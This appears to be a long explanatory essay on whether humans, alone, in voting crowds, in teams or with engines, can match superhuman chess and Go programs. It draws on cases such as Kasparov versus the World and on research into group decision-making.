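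In August 2004 Hydra beat Shredder 8, one of the best commercial programs, by 5½–2½. If Nickel had simply played the moves of a program like that, he would probably have lost, so his own judgement must have added something.

In an interview with Chessfriend.com, which ChessBase published the day before the London match, Nickel said that Adams might draw the match or even win it, because the number of positions a machine examines is "completely meaningless" in quiet positions. To do so, Adams would have to neutralize Hydra's tactics and reach positions that called for long-term plans. Adams lost the match and drew only one game. Good strategy apparently helped little when a player also had to survive the tactics without an engine and with a clock running.

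### How a plan outran the search

Nickel's second win shows what a machine like Hydra could miss. His notes on the two games, *Nickel* and *Hydra*, follow them almost move by move. After 32 moves of the second game, each side had a king and six pawns. Hydra, playing White, also had a knight, and Nickel had a dark-squared bishop. The position was a draw, and Hydra offered one on move 39. Nickel declined because he thought the spectators would want to see the rest.

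Nickel writes that a human playing White would have brought the king to the centre and put the pawns near it on light squares, where the bishop could not attack them. Hydra instead put its knight in the centre and advanced the pawns on the other wing. On move 40 it pushed a pawn to h4, a dark square, although a simple pawn exchange would have drawn. Hydra could still just have held the position by moving its king forward to d3 on move 42, but it retreated the king to f1, and the game was lost.

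After a quiet period, Nickel's king moved through the centre and behind White's pawns, capturing one on b3 and another on a4. Nickel then gave up his bishop for the pawn on h4, and Hydra had to stop dangerous pawns on both sides of the board. Hydra ran out of time in a hopeless position.

Counting from the retreat to f1, Black was first a pawn ahead on the 20th half-move. In one of the main lines after the correct move, d3, the draw becomes clear only on the 27th half-move, when both sides have made a new queen. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines*, Fritz searched about 16 half-moves deep, and Hydra averaged about 18 in ordinary games. With two days a move and so few pieces on the board, Hydra must have searched deeper than that. Nickel's notes quote analyses of an earlier position, with many more pieces, in which Shredder 8 searched 21 to 24 half-moves. So Hydra's search may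 well have reached the loss of the pawn. But a position a pawn down is often drawn, and to choose correctly Hydra had to determine which of two unpleasant lines held the draw.

A person could get this right with far less searching, because two rules of thumb, about the king and the colour of the squares, were enough to avoid the trouble from the start.

The first game was similar, though most of the pieces were still on the board. Nickel prepared a slow pawn advance against Hydra's king, while Hydra played on the other wing and did not break up the centre in time. ChessBase quotes Nickel's conclusion that a machine with the wrong idea in a quiet position "will not correct itself by deep calculation", and that in most of the critical positions days of computing had not improved Hydra's choices. Two games are thin evidence for so general a claim, but they fit the formula for search depth, which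 predicts that a lot of extra time lets an engine search only slightly further towards the end of a long plan.

### What later engines changed

Later engines searched deeper, but the weakness lasted for years. Perlen vom Bodensee's *Machines like it concretely* (2018) describes a correspondence game from 2016 in which White had sacrificed material and could win only by opening a second front on the other side of the board before taking it back. Grabbing the pawn at once would probably have led to a drawn endgame. Stockfish 6 could not find the plan at all, while Stockfish 9 at least began to consider alternatives to grabbing the pawn.

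Edwards exploited the same habit in a game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas. Engines of the time recommended castling because that line wins a pawn, but Black can blockade the pawn and draw. Edwards instead played a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he had worked out was winning. That win was far beyond what the engines could calculate. He won on move 77.

According to Edwards, neural networks ended this period. If the pawns were level at the end of a line, an older program might score the position as roughly equal, with small corrections for things like the position of the king. A network can give a position like Hydra's a low score while the pawns are still level, because similar positions in its training usually turned out badly. The engine can then avoid the loss without searching all the way to it.

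Engines may still be weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place, as Edwards (2023) claims in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*. His game against Sergey Osipov in the world championship final shows how hard this weakness is to exploit. Edwards manoeuvred for 37 moves to induce a single pawn advance. He thought he could force the next one too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another plan and still drew. Edwards had engines checking his moves throughout, whereas an unaided player would have to manoeuvre like this for a hundred moves without ever overlooking a tactic.

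### The missing match

No public match since about 2006 seems to have put an unaided player with days per move against a top engine. Nickel's matches don't count, because he used engines too. One obstacle is the difficulty of supervising a player at home for months. According to the Washington Times (2016), the organizers of the world correspondence championship allowed engines partly because policing players was impossible in practice. The article also quotes the new champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, who said it was impossible to achieve "any significant result" without engines.

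Ljubicic was talking about finishing high in a tournament, which is harder than drawing the occasional game. To estimate how accurate an unaided player would have to be to draw, suppose the player never wins and the engine wins whenever the player makes a losing mistake. If each move has a chance p of being a losing mistake, the chance of drawing a 50-move game is (1 − p)^50. A player rated 800 points below the engine would draw about one game in 50, which means making a losing mistake on about 7.5 per cent of moves. To draw half the games, and so come within about 190 points of the engine, the player would have to reduce that rate to 1.4 per cent.

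Edwards's old games allow a guess at how well a strong player with days per move would do on this scale. If nine in ten of them contain a serious error, and the two players erred equally often and independently, then each player got through about a third of the games without one. That would be enough for a fair number of draws, and not every serious error loses the game. Modern opening books, which an unaided player can use, would also leave fewer moves for the player to find alone.

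But Edwards's opponents were people. A modern engine's moves would pose harder problems throughout the game, so a third is probably too high. An unaided expert with days per move would most likely draw some games against today's engines, mainly quiet ones as White, but lose the match by a wide margin.

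## Crowds and teams against a stronger opponent

More people might help where more time doesn't, because one person can suggest a move that another never considered, or question a judgement that another takes for granted. The main evidence on how much extra players help comes from games that several champions have played against the public over the internet. But the crowd's opponent was almost always human, and only one well-documented team of strong players has played a superhuman program.

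### Kasparov against the World

On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov began a game on Microsoft's website against anyone who wanted to vote. He was world champion, and his rating that July, 2851, was the highest anyone had reached. He played White and made a move every second day. Four young coaches each recommended a reply, the public voted, and the most popular move was played. Each vote stayed open for 18 hours (Krush and Regan, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, 1999). Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters over the four months of the game, but Marko and Haworth, in *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999), put the number in any one vote at about 5,000.

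Microsoft had good reason to supply coaches, since in 1996 Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's predecessor as champion, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters who lacked this kind of organization. The coaches were Etienne Bacrot, who was 16 and already a grandmaster, Florin Felecan, 19, Irina Krush, 15, and Elisabeth Pähtz, 14. Voters could ignore the coaches and choose any other move. On one occasion 2.4 per cent of the votes went to illegal moves.

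Krush, the US women's champion, became the most important of the four coaches. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. It attacked two central pawns but gave up a rook for a knight and two pawns. She checked it with her trainers and told Pähtz about it before the vote. Pähtz recommended it too, and it won with 53 per cent of the vote. Kasparov called it a great move. Microsoft then asked the coaches to stop coordinating.

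From move 10 to move 50, the World played Krush's recommendation every time. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen attributes her influence to how she worked. Most of the other experts ignored the public forum, but Krush took the best ideas from it and kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, replies and known refutations. Members could see which lines others had already ruled out, so they didn't repeat that work and could concentrate on the doubtful branches.

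Stronger players began to send Krush their ideas. One of them was Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won FIDE's world championship while the game was going on. On move 18, the other three coaches recommended the same knight move. Krush recommended a pawn move that Khalifman had found, and it won the vote by 43 per cent to 35. Eight moves later, she again disagreed with the other three, and her move won by less than half a percentage point.

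So the voters did very little of the work of finding moves. Marko and Haworth, both involved in the World's effort, estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' moves. A core of 10 to 20 people did the regular analysis on the forum. The rest were judging moves that others had found, and many were judging the coaches instead. One voter, rated a little over 1800 at the time, commented on Nielsen's essay that by move 18 it was obvious whose move would win the vote, and that there was no longer much point in reading the other recommendations.

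The World also used engines openly. Volunteers formed a computer chess team, shared a program called Crafty and ran a service for evaluating endgames. Kasparov had engines too, and two grandmasters to consult. He also read the World's forum during the game, so he could see what his opponents were planning.

### How the World lost

After move 50 each side had a king and a queen, with one pawn for Kasparov and two for the World. Tablebases now show that this position is a draw, but in 1999 none covered seven pieces, and engines were of little use in this kind of endgame.

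On move 51 Krush recommended moving the king into the corner, but a pawn move that Pähtz preferred won the vote by 39 per cent to 34. It was the first vote Krush had lost in 40 moves. Someone using the name Jose Unodos then claimed to have stuffed the ballot box. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Two moves later another participant, Martin Sims, showed that it was possible by single-handedly giving 5 per cent of the vote to a move that threw away the queen. If 5,000 people were voting, that is about 250 votes, roughly the margin by which Krush had lost on move 51.

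The next dispute came on move 58. Because of an e-mail failure, Krush's recommendation reached Microsoft too late, and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts already knew was losing. *Chess Dispute* (Bean, 1999) reports that Microsoft was by then accepting votes only from Windows users. Annoyed members voted to give away the queen, which Salon's *Microsoft chess* (1999) called "chess suicide". Microsoft overturned the vote because of ballot stuffing, which it had earlier called impossible. On 22 October, after 62 moves, 51 per cent voted to resign.

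Tablebases show that the World still had a draw in the 1999 game after its choices on moves 51 and 52, though these made the defence harder. It lost with a pawn sacrifice on move 54, after which Kasparov could force mate in 83 moves, as Marko and Haworth report. Krush had recommended the sacrifice, and much of the forum agreed with her. Bacrot had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw. On move 58 both main candidates were losing, so the late e-mail didn't change the result. These findings don't support the claim in The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) that the World lost because the mass of voters did not follow the best advice at a key moment.

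The analysts had arrived at the pawn sacrifice partly by looking up simpler positions with fewer pawns. This was risky, because some positions in this endgame are drawn with both black pawns, lost with one and drawn with neither. The decisive mistake therefore came from the best-informed members of the team. The voters had been shown the right move, but followed the coach whose advice had been good for most of the game.

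Kasparov said he spent more time analyzing this game than any other. Nielsen reports his claim that it also took more energy than any other game of his career, including his world championship games. Midway through the game, he told Reuters, in *Chess Champion Kasparov Meets Match on Internet*, that it was like playing "a collective Deep Blue". He was promoting the event and later published a book about it, so he had reasons to praise his opponents, but he clearly found the game difficult. Analysts later concluded that he had probably missed a win on move 38, and the winning line he published for the endgame after move 58 contained a mistake.

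### Carlsen against the World

Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2837, began a similar game on Chess.com on 4 April 2025, playing White. The game was Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in random places, so neither side could rely on memorized openings. Each side had 24 hours for a move, and the World again chose by popular vote. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that more than 143,000 people joined and cast 508,000 votes. On average, about 16,000 of them, or one in nine, voted on each move.

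Five coaches provided analysis. The highest-titled was Benjamin Bok, a grandmaster, and the others were two international masters, a woman grandmaster and an American national master, Dane Mattson.

The game was nearly over on move 5, when 35 per cent of the voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece. The move they played got only 700 more votes. On move 12 the World made a pawn move that surprised Carlsen and, according to Mattson, demoralized the team. Carlsen was happy to see it at first, but then realized he had missed a follow-up three moves later that gave the World an equal position. The voters had either seen something their coaches hadn't or been lucky.

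After that scare the members organized their discussion better. They tried to agree in advance on Carlsen's likely moves and looked for what Mattson calls "anti-candidate moves", tempting replies that would lose the game. They exchanged pieces steadily, reached an endgame with queens and forced a draw by repeating the position. Carlsen said that after the opening they "didn't give me a single chance".

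Sources differ slightly on when the game ended and how many moves it lasted. Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* says it ended on a Monday, which would be 19 May. TarjeiJS, writing for the organizer, says Tuesday, and The Week in Chess gives 20 May, which was a Tuesday. The later date is therefore more likely, and time zones may explain the difference. The Week in Chess counts 33 moves, while the other two count 32. Carlsen moved first, so a final move by him would explain the extra one, and 32 moves by each side is the safer figure.

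Nobody seems to have published the average error per move for either side. The view that the World played well rests on the result, Carlsen's comments and the opinion of The Week in Chess, which called the World's play solid and accurate.

### Anand's game and the Chessgames.com teams

Crowds of similar size can also lose. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, beat about 70,000 members of Chess.com at ordinary chess. The Week in Chess dates the game to 2022, but Chess.com was still previewing it in 2024, 25 years after Kasparov's game, in *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World*, so 2024 must be right.

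The website Chessgames.com organized correspondence games between its members and leading correspondence players, and allowed engines. Arno Nickel, who had beaten Hydra with the help of engines, was the first correspondence grandmaster to accept the challenge. In 2006 he lost with Black to a team of 2,617, and he drew the rematch with White in 2008–09, according to the site's page *Arno Nickel*. He finished fifth in a world correspondence championship final at about the same time. A large team with engines scored 1½ points out of 2 against an expert who was also used to working with them. This may mean that a large team still helps when everyone has an engine, but it can't show what a crowd could do without one.

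### Five professionals against AlphaGo

The closest thing to a test of unaided teamwork against a superhuman program was a game of Go. On 26 May 2017, five of China's best professionals, Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang, played together against AlphaGo at the event in Wuzhen where it also beat Ke Jie. They could discuss every move and try out variations on their own board, according to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017). They played Black and had two and a half hours, followed by overtime at a minute a move. They resigned after 254 moves.

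The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* concluded that playing as a team had not given five top professionals any chances against AlphaGo. After move 64, only a quarter of the way through the game, the professional Tan Xiao thought that the team, playing Black, would find it difficult to win.

However, the conditions gave the team little chance to benefit from working together. The five players had two and a half hours for their 127 moves, or about 70 seconds a move, including discussion. Ke Jie, playing alone, had three hours and more overtime. Chen told Google (2017) that playing as a team was a new experience and required a lot of coordination. The players also treated the game as an exhibition, and AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, said that the day "wasn't really about winning or losing".

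One defeat is also weak evidence of how much consultation helps. A few months earlier, the same version of AlphaGo had won 60 games in a row against professionals online. If the gap had been much less than 500 rating points, the professionals would very probably have won at least one of those games. If the gap was 500 points and consulting was worth 300, the team would still have been 200 points behind and would have lost about three games in four. Even a team that had closed the gap would have lost half of its games. The five players' early trouble is better evidence that they were still far behind than the result is.

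| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 | AlphaGo, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 58,000 voters, about 5,000 a move | 143,000 members, about 16,000 votes a move | 5 professionals |
| Team's time | 18 hours for each vote | 24 hours a move | 2½ hours for the game, then a minute a move |
| Choice of move | Public vote | Public vote | Discussion |
| Expert advisers | Four coaches and volunteer grandmasters | Five coaches | None; all five were experts |
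| Team's engine use | Open | Unknown | None reported |
| Team's result | Loss in 62 moves | Draw in 32 moves | Loss |

### What the crowds gained over their members

Kasparov's opponents were still holding a draw after 53 moves of a very complicated game, even if he had missed a win. They were probably no more than 200 rating points weaker than he was, which would put them roughly between 2650 and 2850. This estimate is a judgement based on the quality of the game, since the result alone can't give a rating.

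A strong player who commented on Nielsen's essay estimated that Krush was 300 to 400 points weaker than Kasparov, and that Khalifman was about 150 points weaker than Kasparov. By these estimates, the World was 100 to 400 points stronger than Krush, and between 50 points weaker and 150 points stronger than Khalifman. A typical voter's rating is unknown, but if it was 1500, the World played more than 1,000 points above that level.

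Nielsen argues that the World became stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. One lost game in which the team had engines is weak evidence for that. His narrower claim, that Krush's analysis tree made the team much better than an uncoordinated crowd, is easier to accept. Karpov's easy win in 1996 fits this, although it too was only one game.

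The World's draw against Carlsen corresponds to playing at his own level, 2837, but a much weaker player could also draw with him. A grandmaster rated 250 points below Carlsen has an expected score of 0.19, which would mean drawing 38 games in 100 if the grandmaster never won. The World could therefore have drawn without being any better than one ordinary grandmaster, such as a coach. There is much stronger evidence that the World played better than its typical member, since a player rated 1500 would expect about one point from 2,200 games against Carlsen.

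The overall record is less impressive than the draw. The public scored half a point in four games against Karpov, Kasparov, Anand and Carlsen, which corresponds to a rating about 340 points below the champions, roughly the level of an ordinary grandmaster. Four games are far too few for a reliable rating, and some crowds were much better organized than others. Still, there is no clear sign in these games that a crowd can play much better than its best members.

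Even if the World played as well as Carlsen, that is still perhaps 800 rating points below a modern engine.

### Experts, time and hidden engines

Most of the team's gain over its typical member came from expert guidance. Kasparov told Reuters he suspected that one very strong player was directing Krush, the coach whose recommendations kept winning the votes. He was partly right, since Krush analyzed more with Khalifman than with anyone except her own trainers. But she also took ideas from many weaker players on the forum, and according to Marko and Haworth, several unofficial analysts found moves that saved the team from an early defeat. Probably only a few dozen of the 58,000 participants, then, contributed useful analysis.

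The effect of time is harder to separate from the effect of numbers. The crowds had about a day for each move, so they should be compared with their best member thinking alone for a day, and nobody has played that game. The champions had plenty of time too, which should have cancelled some of the benefit. The player who commented on Nielsen's essay doubts that the benefit cancels completely, having had trouble beating correspondence opponents rated 1,000 points lower because they could consult opening books and move the pieces around on a board. The same player guessed that three grandmasters rated 2500, analyzing together at a move a day, would be favourites against Kasparov, and that two would be about level with him. If so, a few experts with enough time could have done as well as the World did.

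Engines are a further complication. In 1999 they could check the World's tactics but were not yet good enough to run the whole game. According to Nielsen, Kasparov thought the World probably relied on them too much at one point. By 2025 an engine on an ordinary phone could play far better than Carlsen. Chess.com's rules forbid engine help, but nobody could supervise 143,000 people at home. Even a single member could have swayed the vote by posting an engine's moves on the forum as personal analysis, which honest members could have adopted because the reasoning was good.

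The vote on move 5 suggests that most people were not using engines, because any engine would have shown that the popular bishop move lost a piece. It is weaker evidence about the later moves, when the discussion was better organized and a few persuasive members could have had more influence.

Comparing the World's moves with Stockfish's could help show whether its members used an engine. Engine use would be more likely if the World agreed with Stockfish much more often than grandmasters do in equally difficult positions, and less likely if it steadily made small errors. But with only 32 moves, several of them easy or forced, the comparison would detect only fairly blatant cheating. It would probably miss a member who consulted an engine two or three times, which could be enough to save the draw in a close game.

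## Why adding more people stops helping

The public crowds that played Kasparov, Carlsen and other champions scored about as well as one ordinary grandmaster would have, even though a crowd of 5,000 people knows far more about chess than any one of its members. How much a group gains from its size depends on how it turns many opinions into a single move.

The simplest method is to vote and play the most popular move. This works if voters prefer the right move to any particular wrong one, and if they don't all make the same mistakes. A group can also discuss the candidates until only one line survives criticism. Then only one member has to find the right move, but the others have to recognize it. Or the group can defer to its best player, who is fairly easy to identify in chess because players have ratings, but then it will never play better than that person.

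### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance p of being right, that p is more than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority decision, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows.

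For an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give the figures for larger groups: 75.3 per cent for 11 voters, 92.6 per cent for 51 and 97.9 per cent for 101.

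The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and the group would do much better by following one member picked at random.

A team that makes the right decision 98 per cent of the time has only about a 45 per cent chance (0.98^40) of getting 40 decisions in a row right in a game of chess. This is pessimistic for most games, since many positions have several safe moves. If the theorem's conditions held, about 190 voters would get all 40 decisions right nine times out of ten, and 5,000 would practically never fail. Real crowds of that size do fail, so the conditions can't hold in real games.

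### Choosing among many moves

Chess players usually have many legal moves, so a move can win the vote with only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other move. List and Goodin prove that the theorem extends from two options to many. Voters no longer have to be right more than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. In one of their examples with five options, each voter picks the right one 35 per cent of the time and the most popular wrong one 20 per cent of the time. A group of 101 then chooses correctly 97.4 per cent of the time.

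Adding voters helps a crowd choose the right move unless a wrong move is more tempting. Suppose 30 per cent of players find the right move, 40 per cent pick a natural-looking mistake, and the rest split their votes among other moves. A single voter is right 30 per cent of the time, but a crowd of 101 is right only about 10 per cent of the time, and a crowd of 1,001 less than once in 10,000. The crowd playing Carlsen came within 700 votes of such a mistake on move 5.

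Voters can't tell from a clear result whether they are more likely to be right or wrong. Goodin points out in a later article that, in a choice between two options, a 60–40 split would be expected if voters are right 60 per cent of the time, but also if they are right 40 per cent of the time.

Changing the voting rule probably wouldn't help much. *CrowdChess*, which describes a system for live-stream audiences to play chess together, questions whether plurality voting is the best way to combine their choices. But List and Goodin compare plurality voting with several other rules and find little difference once there are more than about 50 voters. No rule can make up for most voters misjudging the position.

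### Shared errors

Condorcet's theorem also requires voters to make their mistakes independently. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging the judgements of n people then reduces error only as much as averaging the judgements of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

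As n grows, this approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, no crowd is worth more than ten independent voters.

| People | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 98 | 10 | 3.3 |

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. Still, 11 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach the right decision about three times in four. If the votes of such people had a correlation of 0.1, even a crowd of unlimited size could not do much better than that.

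People who never speak to each other still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same evidence or learned to think in the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so a secret ballot doesn't make voters independent in this sense. Chess players study the same openings and learn the same patterns, and in the public games they also read the same coaches. In a more realistic version of the theorem, a very large group chooses correctly about as often as the shared evidence points to the correct answer. If the natural-looking move is right in 95 per cent of positions, even an infinite crowd would get through 40 positions without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time.

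In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) effectively tested voting on chess moves with a huge number of players. They trained neural networks to predict the next move in Lichess games played by humans below a certain rating. Such a network learns roughly what share of those players would choose each move, so always playing the most likely move amounts to holding a plurality vote.

The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, so voting seems to have added as much as 500 points to the weakest group. But the network trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than the best of those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players blunder in many different ways, so their blunders rarely win a vote, while stronger players' mistakes are more alike. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger groups' choices did vary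 less.

Another possible explanation is that 1500 may have been the limit for a network of this kind. All three networks ended up at about that level, and they had to play from a written list of moves without seeing the board. The gains for the weaker groups are therefore better evidence than the lack of a gain at 1500. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the vote only filters out errors. They found no sign that it produces ideas a human expert couldn't have had.

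### Why moves don't average

Crowds do best when they estimate a quantity. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of hundreds of guesses from a competition to judge the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but the median was within one per cent of the true weight, according to *New study improves 'crowd wisdom' estimates* (2018). The high guesses cancelled the low ones. If errors are independent and not biased in one direction, the average of n guesses has a typical error √n times smaller than a single guess. If a hundred people were each off by about 50 kilograms, their average would be off by about 5 kilograms.

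Players' mistakes in choosing a chess move don't cancel out in this way, because moves can't be averaged. For example, there is no move halfway between castling and sacrificing a rook.

Weaker players can also outvote a stronger one. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) concludes that averaging generally beats relying on one person unless the group can reliably identify its best member, as it can on some problems with a demonstrable answer. Chess teams are often close to this exception. If an expert choosing between two moves is right 90 per cent of the time, and two partners are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among the three is right only 79 per cent of the time.

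Moves also have to fit together. Suppose 40 per cent of a team wants to attack the enemy king and 60 per cent wants to trade queens and play an endgame. The second group is evenly split between two ways of offering the trade, so the attack wins the vote 40 to 30 to 30, and the team pushes the pawns in front of its own king. On the next move only one way of trading queens is left, and it wins 60 to 40. The team has now weakened its king for an attack and traded the queen the attack needed, even though nobody changed their mind and no member would have played both moves.

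A vote will also miss a good move that very few people see. If 2 per cent of players would find the move, it has practically no chance of winning a large poll, but a team of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one person who finds it. Discussion could therefore do much better than voting, if that person can convince the others.

### Experiments on groups and individuals

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to five groups of four students and to 21 students working alone. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals had to cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts (53 per cent), and the individuals in 5 of 63 (8 per cent). Shaw thought the groups did better because their members interacted.

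Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, offered a simpler explanation. If a person working alone has a chance p of solving a puzzle, a group of k people contains at least one solver with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Three of the 21 individuals solved the first puzzle, which predicts that 46 per cent of the groups would solve it, and 60 per cent did. For the third puzzle, the prediction was 33 per cent and the result was 40 per cent. With only five groups, neither difference means much. The missionaries puzzle didn't fit the prediction, because three groups solved it and no individual did. Lorge and Solomon found that they could account for most of the remaining advantage by assuming that each puzzle had two stages and that different members could solve different stages.

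The same formula shows why the benefit of extra people runs out. If one player in ten would find a move, a pair finds it 19 per cent of the time, a group of four 34 per cent, a group of ten 65 per cent and a group of 50 more than 99 per cent. After that, more players add almost nothing. If no player of that strength would ever consider the move, a group of any size will miss it.

In practice, adding people can stop helping much sooner. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1952 experiment in which Taylor and Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play a version of "twenty questions". The groups beat the individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) reports a later experiment in which Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave 760 students code-breaking problems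 where each letter stood for a number. Groups of three did as well as larger ones. Hoppe tested Lorge and Solomon's formula and found that it slightly overestimated how well groups of three would do, perhaps because members had begun to interfere with each other.

Groups may be better at rejecting wrong ideas than at recognizing right ones. In Shaw's experiment, on problems nobody solved, most of the suggestions groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared how well groups of four and sets of four people working separately discovered a rule. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only the second-best at recognizing correct ones. That would help a chess team avoid blunders more than find difficult moves.

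The most direct evidence about chess comes from *DeliChess* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), a study of 365 people with basic chess skills in 107 groups of two to five. Each person first worked on three puzzles alone, choosing one of five given moves in each. The group then discussed the puzzles by text chat, and everyone chose again. A choice scored 1 if Stockfish ranked it first among the five, ½ if it ranked second, and so on.

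The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552. But of the 321 discussions, 157 improved the group's score, 50 left it unchanged and 114 made it worse. Somebody had already chosen the best move in 159 cases, but in 60 of these, more than a third, the group's most common final answer was a different move, even though there were only five to compare. In 52 other cases, the discussion turned a minority's correct choice into the most common one.

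Discussion helped most in tactical puzzles, where a player can prove a point by showing a forced sequence of moves. It helped less in positional puzzles, and in endgames the gain on this measure was too small to distinguish from chance. People who disagreed with the group's most talkative member were more likely to switch to that member's answer if it was right or came with more reasoning. Talking more alone did not seem to persuade people. The players were fairly weak and had about six minutes for each puzzle. Because they chose from a list, the experiment tested how well they judged answers more than how well they found them.

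Some groups may also be better than others regardless of who is in them. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 192 small groups tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation. It correlated at 0.52 with how well groups played checkers against a computer, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, but only weakly with members' average IQ. Groups scored higher when members took turns speaking more equally and were better at reading emotions. If this is right, a chess team might gain more from good collaborators than from slightly stronger players.

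Other researchers have had trouble confirming it. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports that Woolley and her associates reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Across 857 groups, the factor's correlation with performance on other tasks was only 0.26. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. It also describes work by Bates and Gupta, in which members' average IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and a pooled analysis of 22 studies, by Woolley and her associates, that supports the original finding. Even if the factor is real, it compares groups only with other groups, so we can't use it to predict whether a team will outplay its best member.

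### Dividing the work

A large team doesn't have to vote on everything or hold one big discussion. It can give each member a different part of the analysis and then put the results together. Krush's analysis tree did this in the game against Kasparov, and Nielsen thinks that nominally stronger players chose worse moves than she did because they knew fewer of the arguments. Chess suits this approach, since different people can examine different replies to the same move. (Amplification, a proposed method for overseeing AI systems, also splits hard questions into smaller ones.)

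Some of the experiments support the idea. Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model shows how people who can each solve only part of a problem could solve it together. In 162 cases in *DeliChess*, no group member initially chose the best move. In 19 of these, the group ended up with a better answer than any member had started with. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had people answer general-knowledge questions alone and then agree on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. This supports organizing a crowd into small groups, although the answers were estimates, which can be averaged, unlike moves in a game.

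None of these experiments compares a voting crowd with an organized team of the same chess players. Krush's team is the best example of an organized team, but one game isn't enough to settle the comparison.

Adding analysts would have diminishing returns even if they were perfectly organized. If 64 analysts could divide the work without waste, they would have 64 times the thinking time of one person, which is six doublings. At 50 to 100 rating points per doubling, the range assumed earlier for a single player, that would add 300 to 600 points. Gaining another 300 to 600 points would take a total of 4,096 analysts. Real teams would gain less, because people often can't tell which line to examine next until somebody has finished the previous one.

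The team also has to trust its members' conclusions. If the choice of a move depends on 20 separate lines, and analysts judge each line correctly 98 per cent of the time, all 20 judgements are right only 67 per cent of the time. A second person could check each line, but that would help only if the two didn't share a misconception.

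## People and engines playing as one team

A team that divides its analysis among many people depends on each person getting their part right. An engine can do the same work much faster and with far fewer tactical mistakes, so the people can focus on whatever the engine does badly. Chess players use the term "centaur" for a person and one or more engines playing as one side.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls his hope that people and computers playing together would produce the best chess ever played. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, he tried the idea in León, Spain, in a six-game match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each with a computer beside the board. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. He thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.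 The samples are tiny, but the explanation is plausible, since both players had far better tactical help than either needed.

### What the person does

Stephen and Cramton (2005), in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, describe how they chose their moves as team ZackS, which won the first big freestyle tournament. They started with usually no more than three candidate moves, which came from their own experience or from the engines' agreement. Each of them then explored different lines on a separate computer. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared how their two main engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, evaluated it.

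Much of a centaur's work happens before the game. Ang (2014), in *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, gives an example from a tournament that year. Alcala's opponent was an engine playing automatically, and another competitor had already beaten it in an opening where the pawns lock the centre. Alcala chose the same opening because he believed engines handled such positions badly. The engine deviated from the earlier game on move 15, but Alcala followed the earlier winner's plan and eventually gave checkmate.

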